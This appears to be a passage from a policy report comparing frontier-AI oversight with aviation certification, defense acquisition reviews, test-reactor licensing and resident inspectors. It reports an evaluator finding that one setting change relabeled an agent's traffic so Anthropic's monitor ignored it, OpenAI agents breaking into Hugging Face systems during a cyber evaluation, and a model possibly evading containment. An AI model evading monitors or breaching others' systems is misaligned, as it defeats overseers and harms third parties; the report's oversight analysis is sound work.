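Change notices, one part of the aviation remedy, transfer poorly to model weights. An FAA engineer with the right document could have seen that MCAS's limit had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but nobody can determine how two models' behavior differs by comparing their weights. A notice that the weights have changed is therefore useful only as a prompt to rerun tests. Notices about safeguards, tools and permissions are more informative because people can describe those changes in words.

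Several warning signs from the MAX have close equivalents in AI:

| Sign of a gap | On the 737 MAX | With a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment is older than the product | Boeing analyzed Revision C; the FAA certified Revision E | Test results refer to an earlier checkpoint than the released one |
| A new ability goes by an old name | Boeing presented MCAS as part of speed trim | The developer calls a day of unsupervised work a minor update |
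| An old worst case excuses a new test | Boeing treated high speed as the critical case | The developer reuses results because the new version is "similar" |
| Reviewers get conclusions without assumptions | The FAA received summaries of the hazard analysis | Testers receive scores but not the settings or failed runs |
| Officials know different things | Flight test staff knew of the expansion; training officials did not | CAISI hears of a change that NSA testers do not |
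| Descriptions disappear late in the project | The pilots' manual lost its references to MCAS | The developer drops a known risk from its model report before release |

People outside the company and the government could check only some of these. Published model reports sometimes identify the version tested, which readers can compare with the released one. But the 2026 voluntary framework does not require companies to disclose which checkpoint the government saw. Publishing an identifier and a test date for each version would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders see when the government's tests had fallen behind the product.

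## Reviewing in stages as a paying customer: US defense acquisition

Boeing expanded MCAS between close reviews by FAA engineers. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tries to avoid such gaps by holding scheduled design reviews. It can insist on them because it pays for the development.

### The reviews and the milestones

A major weapon program goes through a standard series of technical reviews. The program manager must hold most of them unless senior officials waive one when they approve the engineering plan, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. The government's program manager and chief engineer attend with the contractor's design leaders, and others join depending on the subject.

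| Review | What the contractor must show | Who else attends | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements | That it has turned the military's needs into requirements it can measure and test | Military users and the officials who wrote the need | Both sides agree on the requirements and think the budget and schedule can meet them |
| Preliminary design | A design for the whole system and its main parts, backed by analysis or prototypes | Independent specialists and cost estimators | The design will probably work at an acceptable risk, so detailed design can start |
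| Critical design | Detailed drawings, software designs and test results for parts | The same specialists, with manufacturing engineers and testers | The design is stable enough to build and test |
| Test readiness | The test article, procedures, instruments and safety plan | Test engineers, safety staff and, for aircraft, pilots | The test can answer its question safely |
| Production readiness | Suppliers, tools, trained workers and steady quality on early units | Manufacturing and quality specialists | The factory can start without serious risk to cost, schedule or performance |

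Between the critical design and production readiness reviews, officials also compare test results with the original requirements. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) covers the main reviews in more detail.

A review seldom ends in outright failure. The panel usually records faults as action items with deadlines, and the program manager closes the review once the contractor has dealt with the serious ones. The contractor remains responsible for the design. The school's *Technical Reviews and Audits* describes reviews as depending on the completion of key events rather than arbitrary calendar dates, so a late design should delay the review.

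A senior official called the milestone decision authority makes a separate funding decision at each milestone. Milestone A lets a program spend money on developing its technologies and building early prototypes. Milestone B starts full development, normally with the largest design contract. Milestone C starts production. By law, the official may not approve a major program at Milestone B until confirming certain conditions, as Defense Acquisition University's *Preliminary Design Review (PDR)* explains. These conditions have included a completed preliminary design review and technology that works in a realistic setting. The critical design review falls between Milestones B and C, and the production readiness review informs the Milestone C decision.

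### What arrives between reviews

Officials would know little if they relied only on a few large meetings. The documents on the contract's data list and reports from government staff at the larger plants provide some of the missing information.

Cost and schedule reports give a more regular view. On large, risky contracts, the contractor must use a method called earned value management, which compares the money spent with the work finished. Suppose a contractor has budgeted $100 million for a job and planned to finish $40 million worth in the first year, but has finished only $30 million worth and spent $45 million. Each dollar has bought about 67 cents of planned work (30 ÷ 45). If the rest of the job goes the same way, the total cost will be about $150 million (100 ÷ 0.67). A government analyst can do this calculation every month without understanding the engineering.

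Abba (2026), formerly the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance, wrote in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that this policy had stayed essentially the same since 1967. Officials check that the contractor's own accounting system meets minimum standards rather than imposing one. Abba also warned that the method cannot prevent an overrun by itself, because managers have to act on the figures.

### Do early reviews pay off?

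The best-known evidence comes from GAO, which has assessed the most expensive weapon programs every year for more than two decades. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compared 21 major programs by whether they had followed certain practices. One benchmark was releasing at least 90 percent of the design drawings by the critical design review. The percentages are growth in unit cost and schedule.

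| Practice | Programs that followed it | Programs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the preliminary design review before full development | Unit cost −13.1%; schedule +11.6% | Unit cost +33.6%; schedule +46.3% |
| Release 90% of drawings by the critical design review | Unit cost −5.5%; schedule +10.3% | Unit cost +45.1%; schedule +50.3% |
| Test an integrated prototype by the critical design review | Schedule +13.3% | Schedule +43.2% |

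These differences are large, but GAO called them a correlation, and the sample is only 21 programs. A program that uses familiar technology can more easily finish its drawings on time, and it would probably have cost less to develop anyway. So the comparison doesn't show how much a program would save by delaying its review until the drawings were ready.

The department's results remain poor despite all these reviews. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programs with a combined planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from start to first usable capability. Of the 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported cost increases over the past year, totaling about $122 billion. Eight programs postponed tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates, which GAO took as a sign of further delays.

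GAO also examined a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for programs that intend to deliver a prototype or a fielded system within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. GAO recommended that the department require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed.

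GAO has changed its view of the older method. In slides on its 2025 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, it compared its traditional practices, designed for programs centered on hardware, with newer ones for products that combine hardware and software. Under the newer practices, a team builds a basic working version, tests it with users, and revises the requirements as it learns. GAO objects that under the traditional approach, officials fix the requirements years in advance and may receive a weapon that is already obsolete. Frontier models change even faster than military software, so this objection applies to them too.

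### The A-12: good data, no warning

In January 1988, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. The contract had a target price of $4.4 billion, and the companies had to pay any cost above a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The Navy canceled the contract three years later.

The Navy had plenty of information about the program. According to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991), the Navy had paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, and it owned the data behind them as well as data supplied under more than 2,700 requirements. It had also made $1.35 billion in progress payments. But the program was so secret that the Pentagon's cost analysts, including Abba's office, could not routinely see its figures.

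The analysts gained access on March 26, 1990, during a review of major aircraft programs that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered. The first analyst to see the figures called the contract a disaster that day. Gary Christle, the head of the office, checked the figures and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. Navy officials found his presentation "compelling" but noted that he had only just seen the data and knew little about the program.

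John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, received Christle's estimate on April 4. Nine days later, he telephoned the two chief executives. General Dynamics told him the overrun might be $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. McDonnell Douglas expected no overrun. Betti trusted the companies and the Navy over an analyst he considered "a new kid on the block". On April 26, Cheney told Congress that the companies would finish development within the ceiling. According to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, the companies told the Navy on June 1 that they could not absorb the overrun, that the first flight would be significantly late, and that the aircraft would miss some of its performance requirements.

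Accounts differ on what Cheney knew. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the $1 billion estimate never reached him. Abba wrote that another official mentioned it in a briefing for Cheney on April 5, although Betti later told investigators that they had not discussed it in detail.

A Navy inquiry found that the contractors' cost systems were excellent and that government analysts had read the trends correctly, but that no manager had relied on their reports. One admiral had suppressed the adverse figures so that they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* reported that the inquiry also found the contractors had not alerted the Navy to growing cost and schedule problems in good time. The Pentagon's inspector general faulted Betti for not reconciling the two sets of estimates, and Betti resigned in December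 1990. Abba admired both Betti and Christle and later testified for the government against the contractors, so he was not a neutral witness. The lawsuits lasted until 2014.

In the A-12 program, the officials who received the data also wanted the aircraft. Paying for a review does not remove that conflict of interest and may worsen it, because a bad result puts the next stage at risk for the Navy as well as the contractor.

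The Navy's Constellation frigate program also failed, but its problems were public. The Navy began building the first ship before the design was complete. In May 2024, GAO reported that the unstable design had stalled construction, and criticized the Navy for judging design progress largely by the number of documents completed instead of their quality. In November 2025, the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two. It now plans to spend $2 billion on other work and on workforce training and retention at the shipyard. The F-15EX fighter program went better. It entered the middle tier with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years, although it had the advantage of being a new version of an existing aircraft.

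### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered an overhaul of defense buying in April 2025, with an emphasis on speed and flexibility. In November, the department issued its Acquisition Transformation Strategy. Officials will manage related weapons as a portfolio, so they can move money between them more easily. They will also fit test plans to the size and type of each program. During fast-track prototyping, an assessment of technical maturity could look only at whether the parts work together. Congress made further changes in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, including more emphasis on buying commercial products.

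The reforms address the problem that a 12-year program can fail long after everyone involved has moved to another job. The older system also made it hard to control programs through funding. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), programs have to secure long-term funding early, even before the department knows what the military needs. Officials might find it easier to stop a bad project if they could move the money to a better one.

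But a narrower assessment will reveal less about an immature part, and the department has fewer people to notice what the assessment misses. Most programs GAO surveyed in 2026 reported problems with their acquisition workforce and had not refilled the posts they lost. Buying more commercial products will further reduce what the government can see of development, because commercial terms give it far less access.

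### What commercial terms leave out

When the department buys a product that is also sold to the public, standard commercial terms replace much of the oversight it applies to weapons. The department may inspect or test what the company delivers and require repair or replacement, but it otherwise relies on the company's own quality system. It normally receives only the technical data and software license that other customers get, and it cannot demand the cost data it would want for a weapon. A product still in development can qualify as commercial if it evolved from one already on the market and will go on sale in time for delivery. A company could therefore sell the department its next AI model without a government design review.

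In 2025 the Defense Department signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It used a flexible legal authority that is exempt from most procurement rules, so officials could have negotiated to see how the models were developed. The announcements described prototypes for military and office use but no role for officials in training the underlying models. Civilian agencies had even less bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's access for $1 that summer.

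These deals make the government an important customer for a finished product. It can ask for a secure version or a feature. But the developers pay for training from private investment and sales to other customers, so losing a $200 million customer would not stop the next training run.

### What the Pentagon could demand of Anthropic

The limits became public in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

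Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and the results conflict:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk around an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported her finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.
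- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader statute, which covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the ruling.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The judges did not question the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

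The case is unfinished. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would likely agree, citing the court's record in three earlier disputes over executive power.

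So far, the Pentagon can refuse a model whose restrictions it dislikes and keep it out of its contractors' defense work, at least under one statute. Neither ruling required Anthropic to remove the restrictions. The department wanted freedom to use Claude, not access to Anthropic's training runs or test results. A customer that stops buying also loses what it would have learned by using the product. CAISI's separate testing agreement with Anthropic matters more for safety oversight because it does not depend on a Pentagon purchase.

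On a weapon program, the Pentagon and the contractor would have argued about these uses at the requirements review, before the contractor designed anything. The Pentagon came to Claude after Anthropic had settled its policies and trained the model. It could have asked earlier, but as one of many customers it would still have had little influence over Anthropic's answer.

The dispute may also make developers less open. Anthropic had told the government about its restrictions, and the majority cited the company's own description of them as evidence of risk. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, warning that developers could not promise safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. The department can fairly reply that a commander needs to know whether a tool will refuse a lawful order during an operation. But a developer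 that expects to lose business over its safeguards has a reason to describe them vaguely, and testers need precise descriptions.

### From gates on money to gates on training

The department could already use contracts to set gates for customized models. If it paid a developer to build a special model for intelligence analysts, for example, it could hold a requirements review before the extra training began and withhold payment until agreed tests were complete. But these gates would cover only the customization, because the developer would already have trained the underlying model, with its general abilities in hacking or biology.

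For the underlying model, the government would need something other than money to withhold, most obviously legal permission to start the next stage. Without a new law, the gates would be as voluntary as testing is now, and a developer in a hurry could start the next stage before the testers had finished.

The timing of the gates would matter a great deal. Stopping a run halfway through pre-training would leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Developers also reach natural decision points, where a review would cost less:

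1. Before a large pre-training run, officials would check that the developer's pre-training file was complete and that the tests were ready. The money is mostly unspent, as at a preliminary design review.
2. After pre-training, testers would compare the model's abilities with the forecast and decide whether the planned safeguards and later tests were still adequate.
3. Before wide internal use, the developer would show results from the version its staff will actually use.
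4. Before release, testers would check the final version and its safeguards.

Each review should take place once the required work is complete, as the Pentagon's guidance recommends for design reviews. The 2026 order instead offers the government up to 30 days, even if a test breaks in the second week. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a decision within a fixed number of days after a complete submission.

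GAO's drawing benchmark is roughly comparable to the share of agreed tests that the developer has run on the relevant version. An agency could require 90 percent before holding the review, but that figure would only show that there was enough evidence to discuss, since a model could complete every test and still prove dangerous. The agency would also have to read a sample of the full results, because a developer could reach 90 percent with easy tests. Otherwise it would be counting tests the way the Navy counted frigate documents, without judging their quality.

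Officials could adapt earned value into a less burdensome check between gates. A developer would forecast the model's scores on a few hacking and biology tests for each stage of training, then report the actual scores. If the model reached the scores forecast for June in March, officials would know that their test plan was out of date. The developer would not have to reveal how it trained the model. This check would work less well for abilities that appear suddenly or that no test measures, and a developer could inflate its forecasts so that the model would not exceed them.

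The A-12 suggests that CAISI, or another body that does not use the models in operations, should decide whether a model passes each review. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has the same reason to overlook bad results as the Navy officers who wanted their bomber. This is a serious problem for the 2026 order, because the NSA decides which models the order covers and would also be a natural user of a model that is good at hacking. Abba's office had the right number two months before the contractors admitted the problem, but no rule required anyone to respond to it. Testers' adverse findings should therefore reach the deciding body unedited, and any official who overrides them should have to explain why in writing.

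Gates on training would be worthwhile only for a few very large runs. Developers train many small models and often revise released ones, and a formal review of each would recreate the delays the Pentagon is now trying to escape. For the largest runs, the first gate is probably the most valuable and the least expensive, because the developer has not yet paid for the computing and can still change its plans.

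## Controlling the prototype before release

Aviation and nuclear law cover the testing of a new product as well as its sale. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission before flying a prototype, and a reactor developer needs a federal agency's permission before starting a chain reaction, whether or not it ever sells anything. An AI developer in the United States can use an unreleased model internally without anyone's permission.

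### Flying an aircraft before certification

A new aircraft without a type certificate can fly under an experimental airworthiness certificate. In a short application, described in eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the company states the purpose of the experiment, roughly how many flights it needs and where it will fly, and attaches drawings or photographs of the aircraft from three sides. FAA inspectors can ask for anything else they need to protect the public. Permitted purposes include research, flights to show compliance with the rules, training the company's own crews, and sales demonstrations. For these purposes, the certificate lasts up to three years before renewal, and the company must let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request.

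At this stage, the FAA limits the harm a failure could do. It does not yet decide whether the design is sound, because the company is flying the prototype to find that out. eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Under a further rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, the aircraft must stay inside an area the FAA has assigned until the company shows that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics.

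The FAA's standard limits for early flights also allow only the people needed for the test on board. Pilots must tell any passengers on later flights that the aircraft is experimental, and must fly by day under visual flight rules unless the FAA authorizes otherwise, according to the law firm Shackelford. The company may not use the aircraft for airline service or for any purpose the certificate doesn't cover.

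Some limits ease as evidence builds up. A manufacturer must normally fly a new aircraft for at least 50 hours before demonstrating it to customers. The experimental stage can last for years, as it has for Boeing's 777X.

### Test reactors and the Energy Department's new route

The NRC regulates test reactors in largely the same way as commercial ones, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. A developer submits a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then a final safety analysis and a security plan to get an operating license. After startup, it must report incidents and accept inspections. However, Congress told the NRC to regulate research reactors only to the minimum extent necessary.

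In May 2025, President Trump opened a second route with Executive Order 14301, which directed the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories. The order set a goal for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The department may authorize reactors for research and demonstration, while the NRC reviews commercial designs (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the department had previously used this power for a small number of experimental reactors on government property. The NRC only advises on the new program.

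The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which pay all the costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five gates that each project must pass:

1. a partnership agreement;
2. a nuclear safety design agreement;
3. a preliminary safety analysis;
4. a final safety analysis;
5. a readiness review before startup.

The approvals did not take long. According to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), the department approved Valar's preliminary analysis in February 2026 and its final one on April 23. The company's reactor in Utah went critical on June 18.

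By July 4, four reactors had reached criticality, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had exceeded the president's goal. Two of the four, built by Antares and Aalo, were at Idaho National Laboratory, although the order had asked for reactors outside the laboratories. In August, Oklo's reactor, on private land in Texas, became the fifth to reach criticality, and in November the company announced that the department had cleared the reactor for unrestricted operations. By late November, the safety analyses for Radiant and Last Energy had been approved, but both companies were still waiting to finish their readiness reviews.

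The first tests proved less than their number suggests. POWER's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026) quotes the laboratory's director as saying that Antares sustained its reaction at "essentially no measurable energy output". Such a test checks the physics of the core but doesn't show that cooling, controls and shielding work together at full power. A core that has barely run also contains little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous. Antares has since taken the reactor apart to make way for one that it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027.

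The program also moved fast partly because officials privately loosened the rules. They rewrote the department's safety orders and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public, according to NPR reporting carried in OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The department published the new orders a month after that story. The rewrite cut more than 750 pages of requirements, according to VKTR. The department says the program upholds the highest safety standards, but its nuclear office had also asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews (Michigan Public, 2025).

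A prototype's test record can now help its developer get a commercial license. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants rely on analyses and data from reactors the Energy or Defense Department has authorized (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Applicants must still show how the earlier work meets NRC rules and account for anything they have changed since.

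### Models at work before release

Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced models internally ("internal deployment") before anyone else gets them. A company might also keep a model that speeds up AI research to itself for a competitive advantage.

Outsiders know little about how long or how widely companies use their unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so staff could have worked with some version of it for about seven months. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. Neither figure separates released models from unreleased ones, but engineers who already rely this heavily on AI have reason to want the next model as soon as it works.

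The version of a model used inside a company may also be more dangerous than the one it releases. Staff can use the model before its safeguards are finished, and can connect it to the company's own code and training systems. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies scrutinize such models less, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

Few laws cover the use of a model before its release. California requires quarterly summaries that cover it, but a developer can use a model for weeks before officials read about it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would also apply, but Congress has not passed the bill.

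It is debatable whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act covers "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the Union. Stix and colleagues suggested that this could include internal deployment. They read the Act's research exemption as ending once staff start using the system for the company's work, including work on the next model.

A developer has good answers to this in the Act's text. Article 2(1) applies "putting into service" to AI systems, while general-purpose models fall under the Act when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, a developer's own model does not count as placed on the market if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals are not binding, as Stix and colleagues stress when they dismiss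 a different recital. But a company whose staff use a model only in California would also have supplied nothing in the Union.

### What Apollo Research found in other industries

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in seven fields: dangerous biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, drugs, medical devices, test reactors and experimental aircraft. They concluded that where companies can use a product before selling it, the government generally oversees that use through permits or licenses. The table covers the clearest cases.

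| Activity | What US rules require first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a listed pathogen, such as Ebola virus | Registration, with security, biosafety and incident plans | Health department, after a security check by the Attorney General |
| Studying a new chemical in small quantities | An assessment of health risks and a warning to everyone exposed | The company |
| Trying a new chemical on selected customers | Evidence of no unreasonable risk, with a maximum quantity and number of people | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
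| Testing a new pesticide in the field | An experimental use permit, based on earlier toxicity tests | EPA |
| Flying a new aircraft | An experimental certificate | FAA |
| Running a test reactor | Safety analyses and a security plan, or the Energy Department's gates | NRC or Energy Department |
| Using an unreleased AI model internally | No permission | The developer |

The precedents vary more than the conclusion implies. A chemical company doing small-scale research judges the risk itself, much as an AI developer does now, though it has a legal duty to warn the people exposed. The EPA generally presumes that pesticide tests on 10 acres or less need no permit. In both cases the rules tighten as the quantity and the number of people exposed increase. This is a useful precedent for AI because few people would want an agency to approve every experiment.

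Stix and colleagues looked for industries in which accidents, like the ones they feared from AI, do great harm, spread widely and quickly, and are hard to remedy. They put aircraft and reactors in an appendix because they considered threats from aviation and test reactors "usually more localized" than those from a toxic chemical getting into the air and water.

Most prototype accidents stay local, though this is partly because of the rules. A test aircraft that crashes in the ocean kills its crew, but a crash in a city could kill many more people, so the FAA keeps test aircraft away from cities. Reactor accidents do not always stay local. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test and contaminated much of Europe, although it was a working power plant and not a prototype.

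AI accidents can spread. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues are right about this difference, but it strengthens the case for controlling AI prototypes. It is hard to explain why a company needs permission for a test that would probably endanger only its own crew but not for one that could harm strangers.

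Aviation's method of containment is harder to copy. The FAA can assign a stretch of ocean for test flights, and radar shows when an aircraft leaves it. An AI developer has to build the boundary from network blocks, account permissions and logs, and a capable model may find a way around them.

The pathogen rules have a different drawback, because officials work from a list of organisms already known to be dangerous, and nobody can list a new model's abilities before testing it. Aircraft and new chemicals are better parallels in this respect, since regulators allow little exposure at first and more as evidence comes in.

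Internal use of AI also differs from these examples because it is valuable from the first day. A prototype airliner carries no paying passengers, so the FAA can separate testing from business. When an AI developer uses a new model to write its own code, testing and business happen at the same time. NRC rules put a reactor used for both research and business in the commercial class if more than half its annual cost goes to commercial purposes. An AI developer could describe nearly all its internal work as research, so such a test would cover very little of it.

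### Notice, conditions or a permit

Congress could require developers to notify the government before they deploy a frontier model internally beyond the team testing it. Developers would identify the checkpoint, who will use it, which tools it can reach, and what they have found in tests so far. Stix and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that companies share a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) with selected agencies before internal deployment. They recommended telling the public much less, partly to avoid fueling a race between developers. A notice requirement would not depend on an agreed standard for a safe model and would cause little delay. It would fail if officials did nothing with the documents they received, or if developers kept calling wide use "testing". Limiting the number of users, as is done for trying out new chemicals, would make it harder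 for developers to mislabel wide use this way.

Conditions on use would apply to every developer, with no application required, as the flight-test area rule does. Developers might have to keep an untested model off the open internet, limit it to named staff, log its actions, and keep it away from the systems that train its successor. Such rules can prevent harm even if no official reads a notice. But they are hard to write for models that change every few months, and testers sometimes need to give a model the access that the rules forbid. Companies would ask for exceptions wherever a condition slowed profitable work. Officials would also struggle to check compliance from outside, which is one reason to consider embedding evaluators in the company.

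A permit is the only option that would make the developer wait for an official's decision. The pilot program shows that an agency can take companies through several safety gates in less than a year, but an AI permit would have to take days or weeks. The program also shows how a permit can lose its value, because the Energy Department judged the safety analyses while trying to meet the president's deadline and had rewritten the standards in private. An AI agency under similar pressure might approve everything. If it refused often, developers might move the work to another country.

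The best starting point is probably to require notice and a few conditions for the largest models only. A permit could come later for the riskiest internal uses, such as letting a model work unsupervised on the systems that train its successor. To make the wait worthwhile, the agency could follow the NRC's new rule and count results from the internal stage toward any review before release, provided the developer accounts for every change since the test.

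## Placing people inside the company

Conditions on how a company uses an untested product are hard to enforce from an office in Washington. Nuclear, defense and aviation officials therefore keep some of their staff at the companies' sites, where they can watch the work and question the people doing it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. At least two work at each of the country's more than 50 plant sites, over 100 in all. They live nearby, walk through the control room, read the operators' logs, watch safety tests and attend the plant's morning meetings.

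A federal regulation requires a nuclear plant's owner to give NRC inspectors a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identity checks and radiation and safety rules. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The NRC chooses the inspectors, and the owner cannot turn one away. Owners pay for the inspections through fees to the NRC, and they cannot withhold the fees because they dislike a report.

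The NRC grades findings by color. For reactor accidents, green means the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, and red means it raised the chance by more than one in 10,000. White and yellow fall in between. The owner can dispute a serious grade before it becomes final. Serious findings lead to extra inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. Inspectors normally report every quarter, and the NRC publishes the reports on its website without the security details.

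Inspectors on site can still miss a great deal. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the cooling water. Inspectors had noticed symptoms, such as air filters that kept clogging with rust, but had not traced them to the lid. The owner had also given the NRC false information and later paid $28 million in a deal to avoid prosecution. GAO concluded in 2004 that the inspections had given the NRC an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant.

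### Defense plant representatives

The Defense Contract Management Agency has about 10,000 employees. Some work full time in the largest weapons plants, and others travel between smaller suppliers. They inspect parts, watch tests, check contractors' business systems and formally accept finished goods for the government. Standard contract clauses require contractors to give them facilities and help at no extra charge.

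When the agency's staff find a fault, they send the contractor a corrective action request at one of four levels. Workers can fix a lowest-level fault on the spot. A highest-level request goes to top management and can come with a suspension of payments. The agency does not normally publish these requests, so outsiders tend to learn of them from auditors or the press.

In 2007 the agency found that the earned value system at Lockheed Martin's plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which builds the F-35 fighter, failed 19 of 32 required guidelines. The agency did not withdraw its approval of the system until October 2010. For those three years, managers of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon program relied on cost reports that the government's staff considered defective.

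### The FAA at Boeing

Before 2024 the FAA had about two dozen inspectors for Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the 737's fuselage. The inspectors mostly audited paperwork.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so a crew could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Because they did not record opening it, nobody inspected the work. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but it also found that the FAA had failed to make the company correct repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

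Michael Whitaker, who then headed the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off. He planned to raise the number of inspectors to 55 and have them spend more time on the factory floor talking to mechanics. The FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, which gave Boeing a reason to fix what the inspectors found. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

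The closer scrutiny produced results that a paperwork audit could easily have missed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged in one case that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that the company could deliver it on time.

### The first outsiders inside AI companies

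No US law places government employees inside AI developers. The nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testers who see only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

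The first trials were small. In one, in March 2026, a single employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing one software setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that the monitor ignored it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems.

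That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The two nonprofits also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it had patched. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had.

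### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. The company could redact certain kinds of sensitive information from the reports, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

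Anthropic named a partner within days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the evaluators come from Accenture, a consulting firm, and will have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's promise on access is the stronger of the two, but its choice of evaluator is harder to defend, because a critical report could upset a business partner.

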